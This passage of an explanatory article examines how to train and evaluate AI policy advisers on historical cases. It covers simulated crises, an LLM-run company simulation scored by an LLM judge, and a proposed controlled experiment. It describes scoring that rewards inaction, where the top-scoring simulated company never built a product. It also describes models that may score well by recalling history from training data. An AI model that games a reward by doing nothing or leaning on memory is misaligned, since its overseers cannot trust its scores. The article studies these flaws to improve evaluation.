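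The researchers then made the simulated Kennedy take a hard line throughout, and the simulation ended in limited fighting. The first similarity score fell only from 53.50 to 50.88. Because this score barely distinguishes a peaceful settlement from fighting between two nuclear powers, it would be a poor reward for training an adviser.

Similar simulations date back to at least 2023, when *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, by Hua, Fan and colleagues, covered both world wars and the Warring States period in ancient China. The paper proposes checking a simulation against the historical record before using it to ask whether a war could have been avoided. Matching the record doesn't show that the simulation can answer that question, because a model trained on accounts of July 1914 can reproduce the events that led to war from its training data and still be wrong about what would have prevented it.

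### A simulated company judged by history

Ghosh's *Frontier Autolab* scores choices more directly. Its subject is a technology company, but the procedure would suit a ministry. Language models play the company's departments, its board and a "Red Team" that attacks every proposal. The company goes through nine periods from 1990 to 2040, and for the first six, which start between 1990 and 2020, a judge can compare its choices with what really happened. Each of these six periods follows the same loop:

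1. The company receives a dated briefing.
2. Three departments each propose two strategies, and the Red Team attacks them.
3. The chief executive decides what the company will become.
4. The judge, also a language model, reveals what happened in the following years and scores the decision.
5. The judge adds lessons to a "Playbook", which the departments must cite in later periods, and writes the next briefing.

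The judge rates the company out of ten on five things: how well it saw the change coming, its timing, where in the industry it chose to build, its willingness to reinvent itself, and how free its decision was of hindsight, with 10 meaning no hindsight.

In all four runs, scores were 4.3 to 10.0 points higher, out of 100, in the last three historical periods than in the first three. The lessons may have helped, but the judge also tended to find more hindsight in the periods with higher scores. Within runs, the correlation between the total score and the no-hindsight rating was −0.58, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The models probably know the technology of 2014 better than that of 1990, so remembering which companies won may explain much of the improvement. Every run used the Playbook, so the results cannot separate the effect of learning from that of memory.

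In all 24 historical periods, the judge rated the company's understanding of the coming change above its choice of what to build, by 1.9 points on average. In 1996, for example, one department suggested ranking web pages by users' clicks, but the board chose to build an exchange for business documents. If policy advisers behave the same way, training them only to forecast would not improve their weaker skill, choosing what to do. However, the judge already knew which ideas had won, and may have given a memo too much credit for briefly mentioning one.

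The company with the highest score never built a product. Its Red Team set strict numerical conditions for every project, such as requiring 3 of 10 managers to confirm a problem before work could begin, and the company spent fifty simulated years running small trials. The scoring favored it because a company that says little about the future also shows little hindsight. The table gives average scores for the historical periods, recalculated by one rule because the published totals followed different rules in different runs.

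| Run | Average score, out of 100 | No-hindsight rating, out of 10 | Score without that rating, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 | 6.00 | 51.7 |
| 2 | 64.3 | 5.17 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 62.3 | 5.17 | 52.0 |
| 4 (no product) | 66.0 | 7.33 | 51.3 |

The company with no product drops from first place to last when the no-hindsight rating is excluded. The gaps are small, but using scores that include this rating as a training reward would teach inaction. A policy adviser could similarly score well by always recommending further study. It is therefore safer to measure hindsight separately from the score for the advice.

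These results are only suggestive. Ghosh, an independent researcher, did four runs in two days with two models, and in each run the same model played the company and judged it. The later runs probably had access to records of the first, since one of them reused the first run's company names and repeated its main finding. Ghosh discloses these problems, and also that he wrote one board decision himself during a service failure. He proposes a better version with a separate judge, runs without the Playbook, an invented technological history, and periods after the models' training cutoff.

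### What people learn from training

Experiments with people are better designed. The short forecasting course that Chang and colleagues studied came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in the American tournaments. Its researchers randomly assigned volunteers to take the course or not, then compared the two groups' forecasts of events whose outcomes weren't yet known. The course taught general methods, such as starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging several estimates. It didn't take people through past decisions and reveal the outcomes, so the results give little support to teaching from past cases.

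Controlled tests of teaching with historical cases are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from business schools. In an experiment published in 2000, Leigh Thompson, Dedre Gentner and Jeffrey Loewenstein gave management students two negotiation cases. Some students wrote advice for the person in each case, while others compared the cases and worked out a principle common to both. Those who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the principle in a later face-to-face negotiation.

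That result matters for building training cases because the usual exercise, in which the learner reads a case, gives advice and moves on to the next, worked less well. A trainer could instead give a model two episodes at once and ask what they have in common before asking for advice on a third. Language models may not learn the way students do, and negotiating a contract is much simpler than managing a crisis, but the idea would be easy to try.

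### The missing experiment

Two recent studies have carried out parts of the needed experiment. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026), a language model repeatedly sets policy in a simulated economy of a kind central banks use, and is rewarded for good economic results. The tests include shocks modelled on the pandemic and on the experience of the European Central Bank. But the simulator determines what follows from each choice, so the study can't show whether the policies would have worked in the real economy.

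*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gives a model similar past cases before it approves or denies a request. The main requests are borderline ones that the model had approved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Some conditions leave out the past decisions, which helps separate their influence from that of the facts. An experiment on policy advisers would need the same separation, because an adviser that copies the decision in the most similar past case hasn't learned much from it.

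The full experiment would start with four copies of one current model:

| Copy | Further training | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | shows whether training helps at all |
| B | past policy cases, with their outcomes shuffled among the cases | shows what the model gains from practice and overall frequencies |
| C | the same number of ordinary forecasting questions | shows whether policy cases teach anything that other events don't |
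| D | past policy cases with their real outcomes | the method being tested |

The comparison between B and D matters most. Both copies read the same briefings and learn how often each kind of outcome occurs, but only D can learn which situations lead to which outcomes. If D does no better than B, it has gained nothing from the cases beyond knowledge of those frequencies and some practice.

All four copies would then advise on decisions made after the model's cutoff, using briefings saved on the day. They would also advise on older decisions left out of the training. If D outperformed the other copies on the older decisions but not on the new ones, it would probably have learned to use its memory.

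A fair test of the forecasts is within reach. Suppose the difference between two copies' Brier scores on one question has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the trainer wants to detect an average improvement of 0.02. With the same 80% power and 5% limit on false alarms as before, the number of questions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 780

Asking ten questions about each decision would reduce the number of decisions needed to about 80, such as four meetings at each of 20 central banks. The actual number would be higher, because questions about the same meeting have related answers and one global shock can affect all 20 banks.

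Testing the advice itself would take longer than the forecasting test. Experts would compare memos from B and D on the same decision before anyone knew the outcome, without being told which copy wrote which memo. If they truly preferred D's memo 60% of the time, the trainer would need about 195 comparisons, each on a separate decision, to show that preference reliably. Twenty central banks that each meet eight times a year would make that many decisions in about 15 months. They would make the 80 decisions needed for the forecasting test in about six months, and observing what followed would take three more.
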